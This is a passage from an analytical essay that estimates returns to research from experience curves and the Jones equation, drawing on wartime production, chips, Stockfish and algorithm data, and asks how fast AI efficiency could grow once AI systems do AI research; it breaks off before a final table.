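If the wartime exponents are right, an immediate tenfold rise in cumulative production, with everything else unchanged, would cut labour hours by 39%, contract prices by 22% and munitions costs by 12%. The curves fitted without a time trend would give reductions of 44%, 35% and 20%.

When growth has been steady, the correction is simple. If cost fell at a rate m while cumulative production grew at a rate g, and a share s of the fall came from the time trend, then

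w = (1 − s) · m/g

An even split therefore halves the exponent, which reduces any predicted improvement to its square root. If the fitted curve implies a ninefold improvement from some increase in experience, that increase alone would produce a threefold improvement.

Solar panels can illustrate the effect on speed, although nobody has measured the split for them in this way. Their fitted exponent was 0.38, and at the historical growth rate cumulative production took about seven years to rise tenfold. If the industry achieved that growth in one year, the uncorrected curve would predict seven years' worth of price decline. With an even split between experience and time, prices would fall by about four years' worth, with a little over three and a half years' worth from the extra experience and half a year's worth from the time trend.

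A tenfold rise in yearly output speeds up the growth of cumulative production only temporarily. If output jumps tenfold and then resumes its old growth rate, cumulative production at first grows ten times as fast as before. Costs then fall 5.5 times as fast with an even split, and between 4.6 and 7 times as fast with the shares in the three wartime sets. This acceleration fades as the cumulative total catches up with the higher output, and costs eventually fall at the old rate again, from a lower level. Output would have to keep growing faster to sustain the faster decline.

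So the wartime result lowers the estimated effect of a surge in experience but doesn't cap it. Experience in the labour data was growing by about 20% a month, doubling roughly every three and a half months, and costs still responded. Learning doesn't seem to have been limited by calendar time.

The time trend might not stay fixed either. For a tank factory, it includes advances in steelmaking, machine tools and management made elsewhere. A surge in tank production alone would leave most of that work unchanged, but AI systems that could do research in many fields might speed up this background progress too. If everything that used to grow alongside experience sped up with it, the uncorrected curve would be the right one to use. The corrected slope, which is lower, might therefore underestimate the upper limit on the speed of improvement.

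## Research effort as the measure of experience

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied 221 products at one chemical company and found that research explained the steepest experience curves. Research is also the input that AI systems would multiply if they took over AI development, so a curve based on cumulative research effort is the most relevant of the three versions. Economists derive this curve from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Each doubling of cumulative research corresponds to about five doublings of transistor density for computer chips, but only a quarter to a third of a doubling of productivity for the whole US economy.

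### The Jones equation

Jones wrote his equation for national productivity, and economists have since applied it to computer hardware, crops and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. It can be written as

dA/dt = θ · E^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- E is research effort per year, such as the number of researchers at work. It is not the running total, which is S below.
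- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because some of them repeat what others are doing.
- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology improves. If β is 1, a doubling of efficiency halves the percentage improvement that a year of the same effort brings. If β is 0, ideas get no harder to find.

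β is a net effect. Past progress can make research easier, by providing better tools, as well as harder, by using up the simple ideas.

The generalised Moore's law is the special case in which β and λ are both zero. Efficiency then grows at the constant rate θ, however much research anyone does. If β is zero and λ is 1, the equation becomes Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, in which a fixed number of researchers can keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate forever.

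To get an experience curve, divide both sides by A^(1−β) and integrate from the start of the record, when efficiency was A₀:

A^β = A₀^β + βθ ∫ E^λ dt

If λ is 1, the integral is simply the total research effort since the start, S. Once S is large enough to make A₀^β negligible, this becomes

A ≈ (βθS)^(1/β)

This is Wright's law with research in place of production and efficiency in place of cost. Doubling S multiplies efficiency by 2^(1/β), so the returns to research effort, r, equal 1/β.

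The starting term matters when the record is short. Suppose the research done since the record began accounts for only half of A^β. Another 1% of cumulative effort then raises efficiency by only half of what r implies, and a line fitted to such data will be too flat. Lafond and colleagues faced the same problem with goods that factories had made before the data began. Erdil and colleagues point out that it's hard to know how far back a record must go, because that depends on β, the quantity being estimated.

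When λ isn't 1, the result depends on how the effort was spread over time as well as on the total. But if effort grows by a steady percentage each year, A^β ends up proportional to E^λ, and S grows in proportion to E. Efficiency is then proportional to S^(λ/β), which gives

r = λ/β = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of effort)

A forecaster can therefore estimate r from two growth rates without knowing λ or β. This shortcut works well if effort has kept rising and λ is fairly large. Otherwise the estimate can be far off, and for one chess program it was nearly three times too high.

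### How quickly a surge in research pays off

Two technologies can have the same r and still respond very differently to a sudden increase in research. Suppose that in both of them effort and efficiency have grown at a continuous rate of 10% a year, so r is 1. One has no duplicated work (λ = 1 and β = 1), and the other has a lot (λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5). Then effort jumps tenfold and goes on growing at 10% a year from its new level. The Jones equation gives the following efficiencies, as multiples of what they would have been without the jump:

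| Years after the jump | λ = 1, β = 1 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| Eventually | 10 | 10 |

The eventual gain depends only on r, but λ has a large effect on how soon it arrives. The experience curve, which uses only r and cumulative effort, gives the figures in the λ = 1 column. If researchers duplicate one another's work, the curve overstates how much a surge would achieve in the first years, so a speed bound based on it would be too loose.

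Past data rarely allow λ to be estimated separately from β, because under steady growth every pair with the same ratio fits equally well. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, which suggests a λ well below 1. That evidence comes from human researchers, and copies of an AI system might coordinate better than people do, or might duplicate each other's work because they have the same ideas.

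### Computer chips on three curves

Chips are a useful test because researchers have fitted all three kinds of curve to them.

Gordon Moore's early forecasts of chip progress were based on time. In 1965 he predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years (Pillai 2013). The revision halved the predicted continuous growth rate to about 0.35 a year. A curve based only on time can include this change but doesn't account for why the rate changed.

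*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) is the standard study of cumulative output as a measure of experience. It used firms' quarterly shipments of seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992, and found that costs fell by an average of 20% for each doubling of cumulative output. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one. It learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones.

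Before Irwin and Klenow's study, most people in the field quoted a learning rate of 28%. The two traced this figure to a 1979 US Department of Commerce report, which compared the average price of all integrated circuits with total output from 1964 to 1975. The comparison controlled for nothing else, lumped different products together and probably left out Japanese and European production. A later study with similar data on memory chips, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found weaker learning effects after accounting for firms making several products at once, and found that learning was strongest early in a chip's life.

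The physical process behind the curve helps explain that pattern. Chip factories discard every chip that doesn't work. Irwin and Klenow report that as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a product's life, and that with experience the share can fall below 10%. If a batch costs the same to make either way, going from 10% usable chips to 90% cuts the cost of each usable chip to one ninth. Going from 90% to 100% would cut the remaining cost by only 10%. This kind of learning soon reaches its limit, and the industry makes further large gains by moving to a new generation of chips.

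Production experience with one generation of chips gave a firm little advantage in making the next. Irwin and Klenow found that experience carried over in only two of the seven generations, and the effect was only marginally significant in those. The long-run figures for transistors that Lafond and colleagues used imply a learning rate of 44%, more than twice the rate within a generation. Much of the difference probably comes from research that led to smaller transistor designs.

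Even within a generation, the savings may have come from deliberate work. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) attributes the learning curve to activities intended to raise yields and cut costs, rather than to production volume itself. Some of the knowledge was specific to the factory where engineers had developed the process. On this account, cumulative output was partly a stand-in for engineering effort.

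For research effort, the main source is Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They calculate that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If that increase took about 43 years, up to the mid-2010s, research effort grew at a continuous rate of about 0.067 a year. Density grew at 0.35 a year, so

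r ≈ 0.35 / 0.067 ≈ 5.2

| Measure of experience | What improved | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Transistors per chip | Doubles every two years |
| Cumulative output | Cost of memory chips within a generation | Falls 20% per doubling |
| Research effort | Transistor density | Doubles about five times per doubling of cumulative effort |

The time curve and the research curve give different forecasts if the growth of research changes. Suppose the number of chip researchers stopped growing, and assume λ is 1. By Moore's law, density would still double every two years. By the research curve, the doubling time would reach four years after about 15 years and keep getting longer. If the number of researchers instead grew twice as fast, density would eventually double every year by the research curve.

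### Harder to find, but with high returns

Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look". Returns to research can still be high, as they are for chips, where r is far above 1.

The two findings concern different quantities. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage growth in efficiency per researcher. For chips, the growth rate stayed the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold. In the Jones equation, this means that β is greater than zero. But r is λ/β, so it still exceeds 1 if ideas get harder to find slowly enough that β is smaller than λ.

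For chips, if λ is 1, β is about 0.19. Each doubling of density then multiplies the number of researchers needed to keep up the pace by 2^0.19, an increase of about 14%. Density doubled between 21 and 22 times in 43 years, rising about three-million-fold. Compounding 14% over that many doublings gives the 18-fold increase in researchers.

If β is positive, progress cannot speed up while human research labour stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues test for this kind of acceleration using the exponent on A in the Jones equation, 1 − β. The exponent would have to be above 1, which requires a negative β, and they report that it is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. On the figures here it is about 0.8 for chips, so with a fixed number of human researchers, progress in chips would slow down despite the high r. The value r = 1 separates accelerating from slowing progress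 only when better technology itself adds to research effort, as it would if AI systems did AI research.

The blog Nintil re-examined the chip data in 2020 and suggested that constant research productivity may have been a poor benchmark from the start. Budgets in successful industries tend to grow exponentially, while many technologies improve at a steady rate, so dividing the rate by the budget gives falling research productivity. On this view, the fall doesn't show that science is getting worse. The objection doesn't undermine r, which is a ratio of growth rates and doesn't depend on what anyone expected research productivity to be. But it is a good reason not to read the 18-fold fall as a sign that chip progress was about to end.

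### The whole economy

For an economy, A is total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. In the data that Bloom and colleagues used, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Their method, which assumes that λ is 1, gives a β of about 3.1 and an r of about 0.32. With a β of 3.1, each time productivity doubles, sustaining the same growth rate takes more than eight times as many researchers.

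Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of the Jones equation with random shocks to the same data and got an r of about 0.25. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises their work, describes this as even more pessimistic than the original estimate. The difference is small in practice, since a tenfold increase in cumulative research would multiply productivity by 2.1 if r is 0.32 and by 1.8 if it is 0.25.

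A bigger problem is that the data hardly show that research affected productivity at all. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so for estimating λ and β separately, the 67 years of data are equivalent to about three. Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. When they repeated the fit on 100 random resamplings of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. A formal test could not reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13).

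If λ were zero, productivity would have risen regardless of how many researchers there were, and the estimate of r would mean nothing. Few people believe this, but the evidence that research matters has to come from outside these two series. The same problem made it hard to separate the effects of time and cumulative production for manufactured goods. If we assume that research drove productivity, the ratio r can be estimated much more precisely than λ or β. Excluding the resamplings with a negative λ, Erdil and colleagues found a median r of 0.251 and a standard error of 0.056.

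### How the choice of measure changes r

The r for chips is about 16 times the r for the economy. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference between the two kinds of research, but the two numbers also measure different outputs. Transistor density is an engineering quantity, and a chip with twice the density isn't necessarily worth twice as much to its users. Total factor productivity covers haircuts and house-building as well as electronics.

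The choice of unit affects r even within one technology. The number of transistors per square millimetre is proportional to the square of the number per millimetre, so if we measured progress per millimetre, the growth rate would be half as high and r would be 2.6 instead of 5.2 for the same chips. If we used the price per transistor, which fell at a rate of about 0.5 a year in Lafond and colleagues' data, r would be about 7.4, although that series covers somewhat different years.

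More generally, raising any measure of efficiency to a power k multiplies r by k. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure for which exponential growth in research should eventually produce exponential growth in efficiency. That rules out some measures, such as the logarithm of density, but allows both density and its square root. A forecast should use the unit in which we want the answer. Nintil notes that transistor counts are the most favourable measure of chip progress, because other measures, such as the speed of a single program, have slowed more. But r would fall below 1 only if chips had improved by less than about 7% a year.

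Productivity statistics have similar problems. To calculate productivity growth, statisticians must estimate real output by removing the effect of price changes, then decide how much of its growth to credit to education and capital. For China after 1978, one estimate based on official output figures puts productivity growth at 3.6% a year, while another, which starts from a higher level of output in 1978, puts it near zero. For any given growth in research, r is proportional to productivity growth, so the same economy could have a substantial r or an r of about zero depending on which output series we use.

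Analysts must convert research budgets into research effort. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by the wages of skilled workers to get a number of "effective researchers". For the US economy, they use the average earnings of men with at least four years of college as the wage. Erdil and colleagues point out that this treats a graduate in 1949 as equivalent to a graduate in 2015.

Nintil's recalculation for chips gives an idea of how much the conversion matters. It covers the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the firms that supply chip factories with equipment, whose combined research spending rose 15.6-fold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil takes transistor counts to have grown by 35% a year, or 404-fold over the period. The three ways of converting the budget then give:

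| Research spending divided by | Growth in effort, 1995–2015 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.6-fold | 2.2 |
| Consumer prices | 10-fold | 2.6 |
| Wages of skilled workers | 8.1-fold | 2.9 |

Wages rose faster than prices, so dividing by wages gives slower growth in effort and a higher r. (Nintil's own figure for consumer prices is 8.3-fold, but that assumes prices rose by 80%, while the inflation rate it quotes for the period is 55.5%.)

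All three values are well below 5.2, mainly because research effort in this group of firms grew by more than 10% a year, compared with about 7% in the longer record. The choice of firms matters at least as much as the deflator. Between 1996 and 2015, unadjusted research spending rose 6.7-fold at Intel and 2.4-fold at AMD. With the same growth in transistors, r is 3.0 with Intel's budget and 6.6 with AMD's. But AMD has TSMC make its chips, so AMD's budget leaves out much of the research behind them.

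Erdil and colleagues describe this as a general problem. A narrow count of researchers usually grows faster than a broad one, because it starts from a lower base, and so it gives a lower r. A broad count includes people whose work had little to do with the technology. Erdil and colleagues also cite Guzey and colleagues, who argue that the findings of Bloom and colleagues change under other reasonable measures of research, especially for chips. Nintil viewed the findings more favourably, because research productivity fell for every combination of firms and deflators it tried. The chip figures here partly support both positions. Every version has a positive β and an r above 2, but the highest r is more than three times the lowest.

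For many technologies, nobody can construct a sensible measure of research. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of artificial light, which has fallen enormously over the long run, but they could not work out which research to count because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall. They reported only the cases where they could match research to a product with some confidence, so technologies that depend heavily on ideas from other fields are probably missing from the evidence on r.

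Outside ideas also bias the estimates for the included cases, as Nordhaus described for production. If half of the growth in density came from advances in other fields, such as chemistry or optics, an increase in chip research alone would have an r of 2.6, not 5.2. Erdil and colleagues give software as another example, since a count of programmers leaves out the growing computation available for experiments.

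Reverse causality is a problem here too, because better chips pay for larger research budgets and firms spend more on fields that look promising. To measure r properly, researchers would need a large change in research effort that had nothing to do with how fast the technology was improving, comparable to the wartime surge in production. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a change in their own study and found none suitable.

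## Returns to research in chess engines, solvers and computer vision

Research on algorithms resembles AI research more closely than work on chips or aeroplanes does, and a few cases have enough data to estimate r. The best-documented case is the chess engine Stockfish, with an r of about 0.83. Estimates for four other kinds of software lie between 1.1 and 3.5, but each depends on a single growth rate. The evidence is too weak to tell whether r for software is above or below 1.

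### Software has no production count

Cumulative production is hard to define for software. Boeing's workers got better at building B-17s as they repeated most of the work for each new plane, but programmers write a program only once. Another million downloads of the free chess engine Stockfish would take almost no labour and wouldn't make it better at chess.

Research effort is hard to measure, but it has a clear connection to better code. Counting releases works less well because Stockfish only reached version 19 in 2026, and each release bundles many small changes. Use is also a weaker measure, because most games that people play with an engine contribute nothing to its development. Use does sometimes produce data that improves the next version, and the Stockfish team calls the open data from another engine, Leela Chess Zero, essential for training its neural networks.

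### From chess ratings to computing time

Chess players and engines have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score of a match. Erdil and colleagues needed a measure of efficiency instead. An engine plays better when it has longer to think, so they treated a rating gain from better code as equivalent to extra computing time. According to *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish wiki, making the program 1% faster adds about 1.43 points in long games. Extending that relationship to larger gains gives

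efficiency gain = exp(rating gain / 143)

so every 99 points count as a doubling of efficiency.

They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays proposed versions of Stockfish against the existing one. A major contributor to Stockfish recommended this measure. It roughly counts the ideas developers tried, which is probably more informative than counting developers, since many are volunteers who give varying amounts of time.

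Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the Jones equation, with random shocks, to 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. With that λ, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31%.

The two estimates differ because Stockfish had not reached steady growth. If r is 0.83, tests growing by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. In the fitted model, Stockfish improved much faster than that because early improvements were easy to find, and its progress should slow even if testing keeps growing at the same rate.

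Later ratings are consistent with a slowdown. In the Computer Chess Index (2026), which tests releases on fixed hardware, Stockfish gained 32 to 41 points a year from late 2016 to early 2020, depending on the test conditions. From mid-2023 to January 2026, it gained 8 to 17 points a year.

The Stockfish data also provide some evidence that research effort matters at all, which the data for the US economy did not. Erdil and colleagues rejected a λ of zero (p = 0.004). They also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, once with the test counts and once without. The version with test counts gave the remaining data about 16 times the probability that the version without them did. They describe this evidence as weaker than they would like.

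### How the conversion affects r

The standard error is 0.15, so an r slightly above 1 is quite possible. Epoch AI treats the Stockfish result as weak evidence against runaway progress in AI software, and gives it more weight than the estimates for other software because the data are better. But a different conversion from ratings to computing time could move r well above 1.

The figure of 1.43 points per 1% is meant for speedups of less than about 5%, but Erdil and colleagues applied it to a decade of progress. *Useful data* also reports that Stockfish gained 218 points in long games when given eight times its usual thinking time. The formula converts 218 points into a factor of only 4.6. Raising the formula's result to the power of 1.36 would give the correct factor of eight, but would also multiply r by 1.36, to about 1.1.

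Later versions suggest a larger correction. *Useful data* reports that in long games, Stockfish 14 needed about 16 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well, though this seems to be an extrapolation, since the listed tests only go up to eight times. With equal time, Stockfish 17 was 164 points stronger, which the formula converts into a factor of 3.1. If the whole record needed the same correction, r would be about 2.

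Ratings also depend on the opening positions. With a different set of openings, the same two versions were only 72 points apart. This is because top engines draw nearly every game from a balanced position, according to the Stockfish documentation. An engine that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 is clearly better than its opponent, but its rating is only about 60 points higher. If draws became more common as Stockfish improved, later research would look less productive than it was, and the estimate of r would be too low.

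Other errors would make r too high. The test counts leave out the work of training neural networks, which Stockfish adopted in 2020. By version 14, developers had a trainer that ran on graphics chips, and for version 19 they used hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had scored. If these inputs grew faster than the number of tests, total research effort grew faster than Erdil and colleagues assumed. The tests also need computing power, and according to the Stockfish team, Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores by version 16. The r for Stockfish therefore does not measure what more programmers could achieve with the same computers.

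Because of these problems, the plausible range for Stockfish is much wider than the standard error implies and probably includes values from about 0.5 to 2.

### Four estimates from one growth rate each

For most software, nobody has a detailed record of efficiency over time. Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement for each of four fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, in this case on Atari games. SAT solvers look for values of the variables that make a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best solution, such as a production plan, to a problem with linear constraints.

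One growth rate can't determine λ, β and the pace of research, so the researchers used Bayesian inference. They began with wide ranges of possible values for λ and β, which gave r a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37. They then gave more weight to the combinations that made the observed improvement likely. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

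| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Yearly growth in authors | r from dividing growth rates | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 64% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 46% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 7% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

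(The growth in authors is a continuous rate, worked out from the other figures.)

The medians are close to the simple ratios, or somewhat below them. This is partly because Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions under which efficiency typically grows at r times the rate of research effort. They warn that this choice significantly affects the results, and that one data point isn't enough to test whether the model fits. For Stockfish, the simple ratio was nearly three times the fitted value. If it were too high by the same factor for computer vision, r would be about 0.5, and the error couldn't be detected from the vision data.

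Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the growth rate behind it is the least directly measured of the four. Erdil and colleagues took a study's finding that better algorithms had helped SAT solvers at least as much as better hardware had, and combined it with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found slower progress in SAT competitions from 2007 to 2011, where performance improved by 5% to 15% a year. If the number of authors grew at the rate in the table, simple division gives an r between 0.6 and 1.7. Progress was faster on some groups of problems. On 189 problems from industry or designed by hand, the best solving time fell by 19% a year, which implies an r of 2.5.

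Grace trusts competitions more than retrospective comparisons, because people who choose the problems afterwards may pick the ones that show the most progress. The four fields that Erdil and colleagues used may be a similarly biased sample, since researchers are more likely to publish a rate of improvement for a field that is improving.

### Authors as a measure of effort

An author count gives a student with one paper the same weight as a full-time researcher with ten, and it misses company researchers who don't publish. These problems would cancel out if the mix of these groups stayed the same over time, but it probably changed as computer vision became commercially valuable.

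The estimate also depends on which subject is used to count researchers. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose papers were also about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Few people worked on deep learning in 2012, so the count grew very quickly. Researchers who switched to neural networks from older methods would be counted as new, although they had already been working on vision. If true effort grew half as fast as the count, r would be 2.9 instead of 1.45.

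The author count for SAT solvers, which grew by only 8% a year, could instead understate the growth in research effort. If hours of work or computing power per author also rose, r was lower than the estimate.

### Gains from faster computers

Grace found that in most areas with usable data, algorithms had contributed about 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware. The similarity is surprising if the two kinds of progress are independent. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that many are impractical to explore until computers improve. On this view, algorithms for parallel processors should have kept improving when the speed of single processors stalled, while progress on other algorithms should have slowed.

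In a well-known example from computer vision, a neural network won the main image recognition competition in October 2012 with an error rate of about 15%, while other entries had about 25%. Grace quotes an email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of such networks, who wrote that the winners had used his "good old" method with a few tricks. He attributed their success to an extremely efficient implementation on graphics chips, which let them train a network in about a week and spend eight months trying variations. The computer vision data that Erdil and colleagues used begin in 2012.

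Running old and new programs on the same machine removes the direct benefit of faster hardware from the comparison, but not the benefit researchers got from faster experiments. If computing power had doubled every two years and contributed as much to SAT research as the researchers did, total effort would have grown by about 21% a year instead of 8%, and r would fall from 4.2 to 1.6. If the number of researchers then rose while their computers stayed the same, the returns would be half that, 0.8. No one has measured this split for SAT solvers, but the example shows that even the highest of the four estimates could fall below 1 for researchers alone.

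### Half of algorithms barely improve

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) provides the broadest record of algorithmic progress. It uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 "families" of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list. It includes only methods that guarantee an exact answer, and counts a new method as an improvement if it needs fewer steps in the worst case as the problem grows.

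For a problem with a million items, going from n² steps to n log n cuts the work by a factor of about 50,000. With a thousand items, the same discovery cuts it by a factor of only 100. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the size of the problem:

| Number of items | Median yearly improvement | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
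| One billion | 28% | 43% |

About half of the families improved little or not at all. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because someone found a practical method for a problem that had previously required too much computation to solve.

These algorithm families improved in sudden steps, not along anything like Wright's smooth line. After its first algorithm, a family had an average of only 1.44 improvements. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families then known, but improvements became less common after that. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached a proven mathematical limit, that the remaining ideas were harder to find, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods.

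Whole programs usually improve more steadily, because developers can combine many small changes. Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades, with roughly half of the gain coming from hardware. Progress was fairly smooth from the 1960s until the last few years of the record, when most of the gains came in one or two jumps from a program called Rybka. Stockfish also jumped in 2020, when version 12 added a neural network to evaluate positions. The Computer Chess Index rated it between 90 and 168 points above the version released less than eight months earlier. By the formula that Erdil and colleagues used, that is an efficiency gain of 1.9 to 3.2 times.

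Erdil and colleagues allowed for sudden jumps in their model of Stockfish, but jumps as large as the one in 2020 were still uncommon in their simulations. An experience curve for software could therefore predict the average pace over a decade fairly well and still miss a doubling within a few months. AI training combines many techniques, so its average progress is likely to be smoother than a single algorithm's, but one important discovery could still cause a jump.

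In the other records, gains also tended to be larger for larger or harder problems. In the SAT competitions, solving times fell by 24% a year for problems that had taken more than 100 seconds and by 9% for those that had taken less than one second. Stockfish 17's advantage over version 14 was equivalent to 16 times the thinking time in long games but only 6 times in short ones. The value of r for software can therefore depend on the scale at which people use it. With the same growth in research, r for the median family that Sherry and Thompson studied would be about four times as high for a billion items as for a thousand.

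### Running, training and learning from fewer examples

A model of AI systems improving their own software must include an estimate of how much research they can do with a fixed amount of computing power. The relevant measure is how efficiently a system runs, since halving the computation needed for an hour of AI research lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

The data for chess engines and solvers measure this kind of efficiency, but neither field is much like modern AI research. The two fields closer to AI have less suitable measures, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The computer vision data cover the computation needed to train a network to a given accuracy, and the reinforcement learning data cover how much experience of a game a program needs to reach a given score. A program could learn from half as many games while doing more computation on each one, so it might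 take no less computation to train or run.

Running efficiency may rise with training efficiency, but not necessarily at the same rate. If it grew only as the square root of training efficiency, the r of 1.44 for computer vision would fall to 0.72. More efficient training also lets a company build a more capable system with the same computation, which could be worth more than extra copies of the old one. To include that benefit in r, we would need to know how much better a more capable system is at research.

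Whether a field seems to be slowing down can depend on how progress is measured. In 2013, Grace described progress in many areas of machine learning, measured by percentage accuracy, as steeply diminishing. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that machine learning has since progressed faster, but the measure also matters. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy adds one percentage point and halves the number of errors. If the computation needed to reach 98% halved each year, efficiency would double every year even if accuracy hardly moved.

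## What each curve implies once AI does the research

When AI systems do the research that improves AI, progress adds to the experience that drives further progress. The effect depends on how the curve measures experience. If progress depends on time alone, automating research doesn't change its speed. If it depends on production, AI can improve only as fast as output accumulates. If it depends on research effort, progress slows down when r is below 1 and speeds up when r is above 1. But r doesn't determine the initial pace, so progress that starts fast enough could still make AI a thousand times more efficient within two years, even while slowing down.

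### If progress depends on time

Under the generalised Moore's law, efficiency grows at the same rate whoever does the research. Genewein and colleagues put the gain from better algorithms at 3x a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take 2.1 years, even if a million AI researchers replaced the human ones.

This would be a very simple bound, but it requires research to have no effect on progress, and the Stockfish data count against that.

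The bound also fails if progress depends on the time that researchers experience. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. In the model, computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI systems take over the work behind this trend. Each doubling still takes two years of the AI researchers' experienced time, as under Moore's law, but they think twice as fast after each one. The first doubling therefore takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, and the third takes half a year, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

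Ord notes that the model leaves out a lot, including the growing amounts of labour and capital that Moore's law has needed. But it still shows that a steady trend in calendar time is a weak basis for a bound, since the trend may have been steady only because human researchers all think at about the same speed.

### If progress depends on production

One possible measure of cumulative production for AI is the total output of AI chips. If chips have a learning rate of 20% and cumulative output doubles every nine months, a tenfold fall in cost requires 10.3 doublings, or 7.7 years. With the 44% learning rate from the long-run transistor data, the same fall would take about three years.

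On this curve, AI systems can speed up progress only by increasing the number of chips that factories make, because designing better chips doesn't count as experience. If they cut the doubling time of cumulative output to four and a half months, the tenfold fall would take a little under four years instead of nearly eight.

Chip production has its own feedback loop because cheaper chips sell better and higher sales add to experience. In the simplified demand model that Lafond and colleagues used, with a learning rate of 20%, this loop accelerates on its own only if a 1% price cut raises sales by more than 3.1%. Even then, manufacturers would have to build factories fast enough to meet the demand.

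### If progress depends on research effort

Research effort is different because AI systems can supply it directly. Epoch AI suggests measuring efficiency by how many hours of human-equivalent research a given amount of computation can produce. If AI systems do all the research and computing power stays fixed, research effort is then proportional to efficiency:

E = cA

The constant c depends on how much computing power the AI researchers have. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

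dA/dt = θ · (cA)^λ · A^(1−β) = θc^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = θc^λ · A^(λ−β)

The exponent λ − β decides what happens as A rises. Since r is λ/β, there are three cases:

- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and progress is exponential.
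- If r is above 1, the growth rate rises and each doubling takes less time than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold by adding up feedback loops. One loop runs directly from existing technology to further discoveries and has a strength of 1 − β. The other runs through AI labour, so it is missing when humans do the research. Its strength here is λ. Progress accelerates if the two strengths add up to more than 1, so λ must exceed β.

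Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had found a version of this threshold when he improved Solomonoff's model. According to Ord, Moravec noticed that computers could produce runaway growth even if they sped up quadratically rather than exponentially, but not if they sped up only linearly. If effort is the time that AI researchers have experienced, a quadratic speed-up corresponds to an r of 2 and a linear one to an r of 1.

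The threshold is easiest to understand when λ is 1. By the definition of r, doubling efficiency requires multiplying cumulative research effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI workforce is also twice as productive as it was during the previous doubling, so the time required changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 0.83, the Stockfish estimate, each doubling takes 2.31 times as much research as the last, so a workforce twice as large takes 1.15 times as long to finish it. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research, and the larger workforce finishes it in 0.89 times as long.

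Let D be the time the first doubling takes. The time for ten doublings, a gain of 1,024 times, is the sum of a geometric series. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a λ of 0.4, close to the fitted value for Stockfish:

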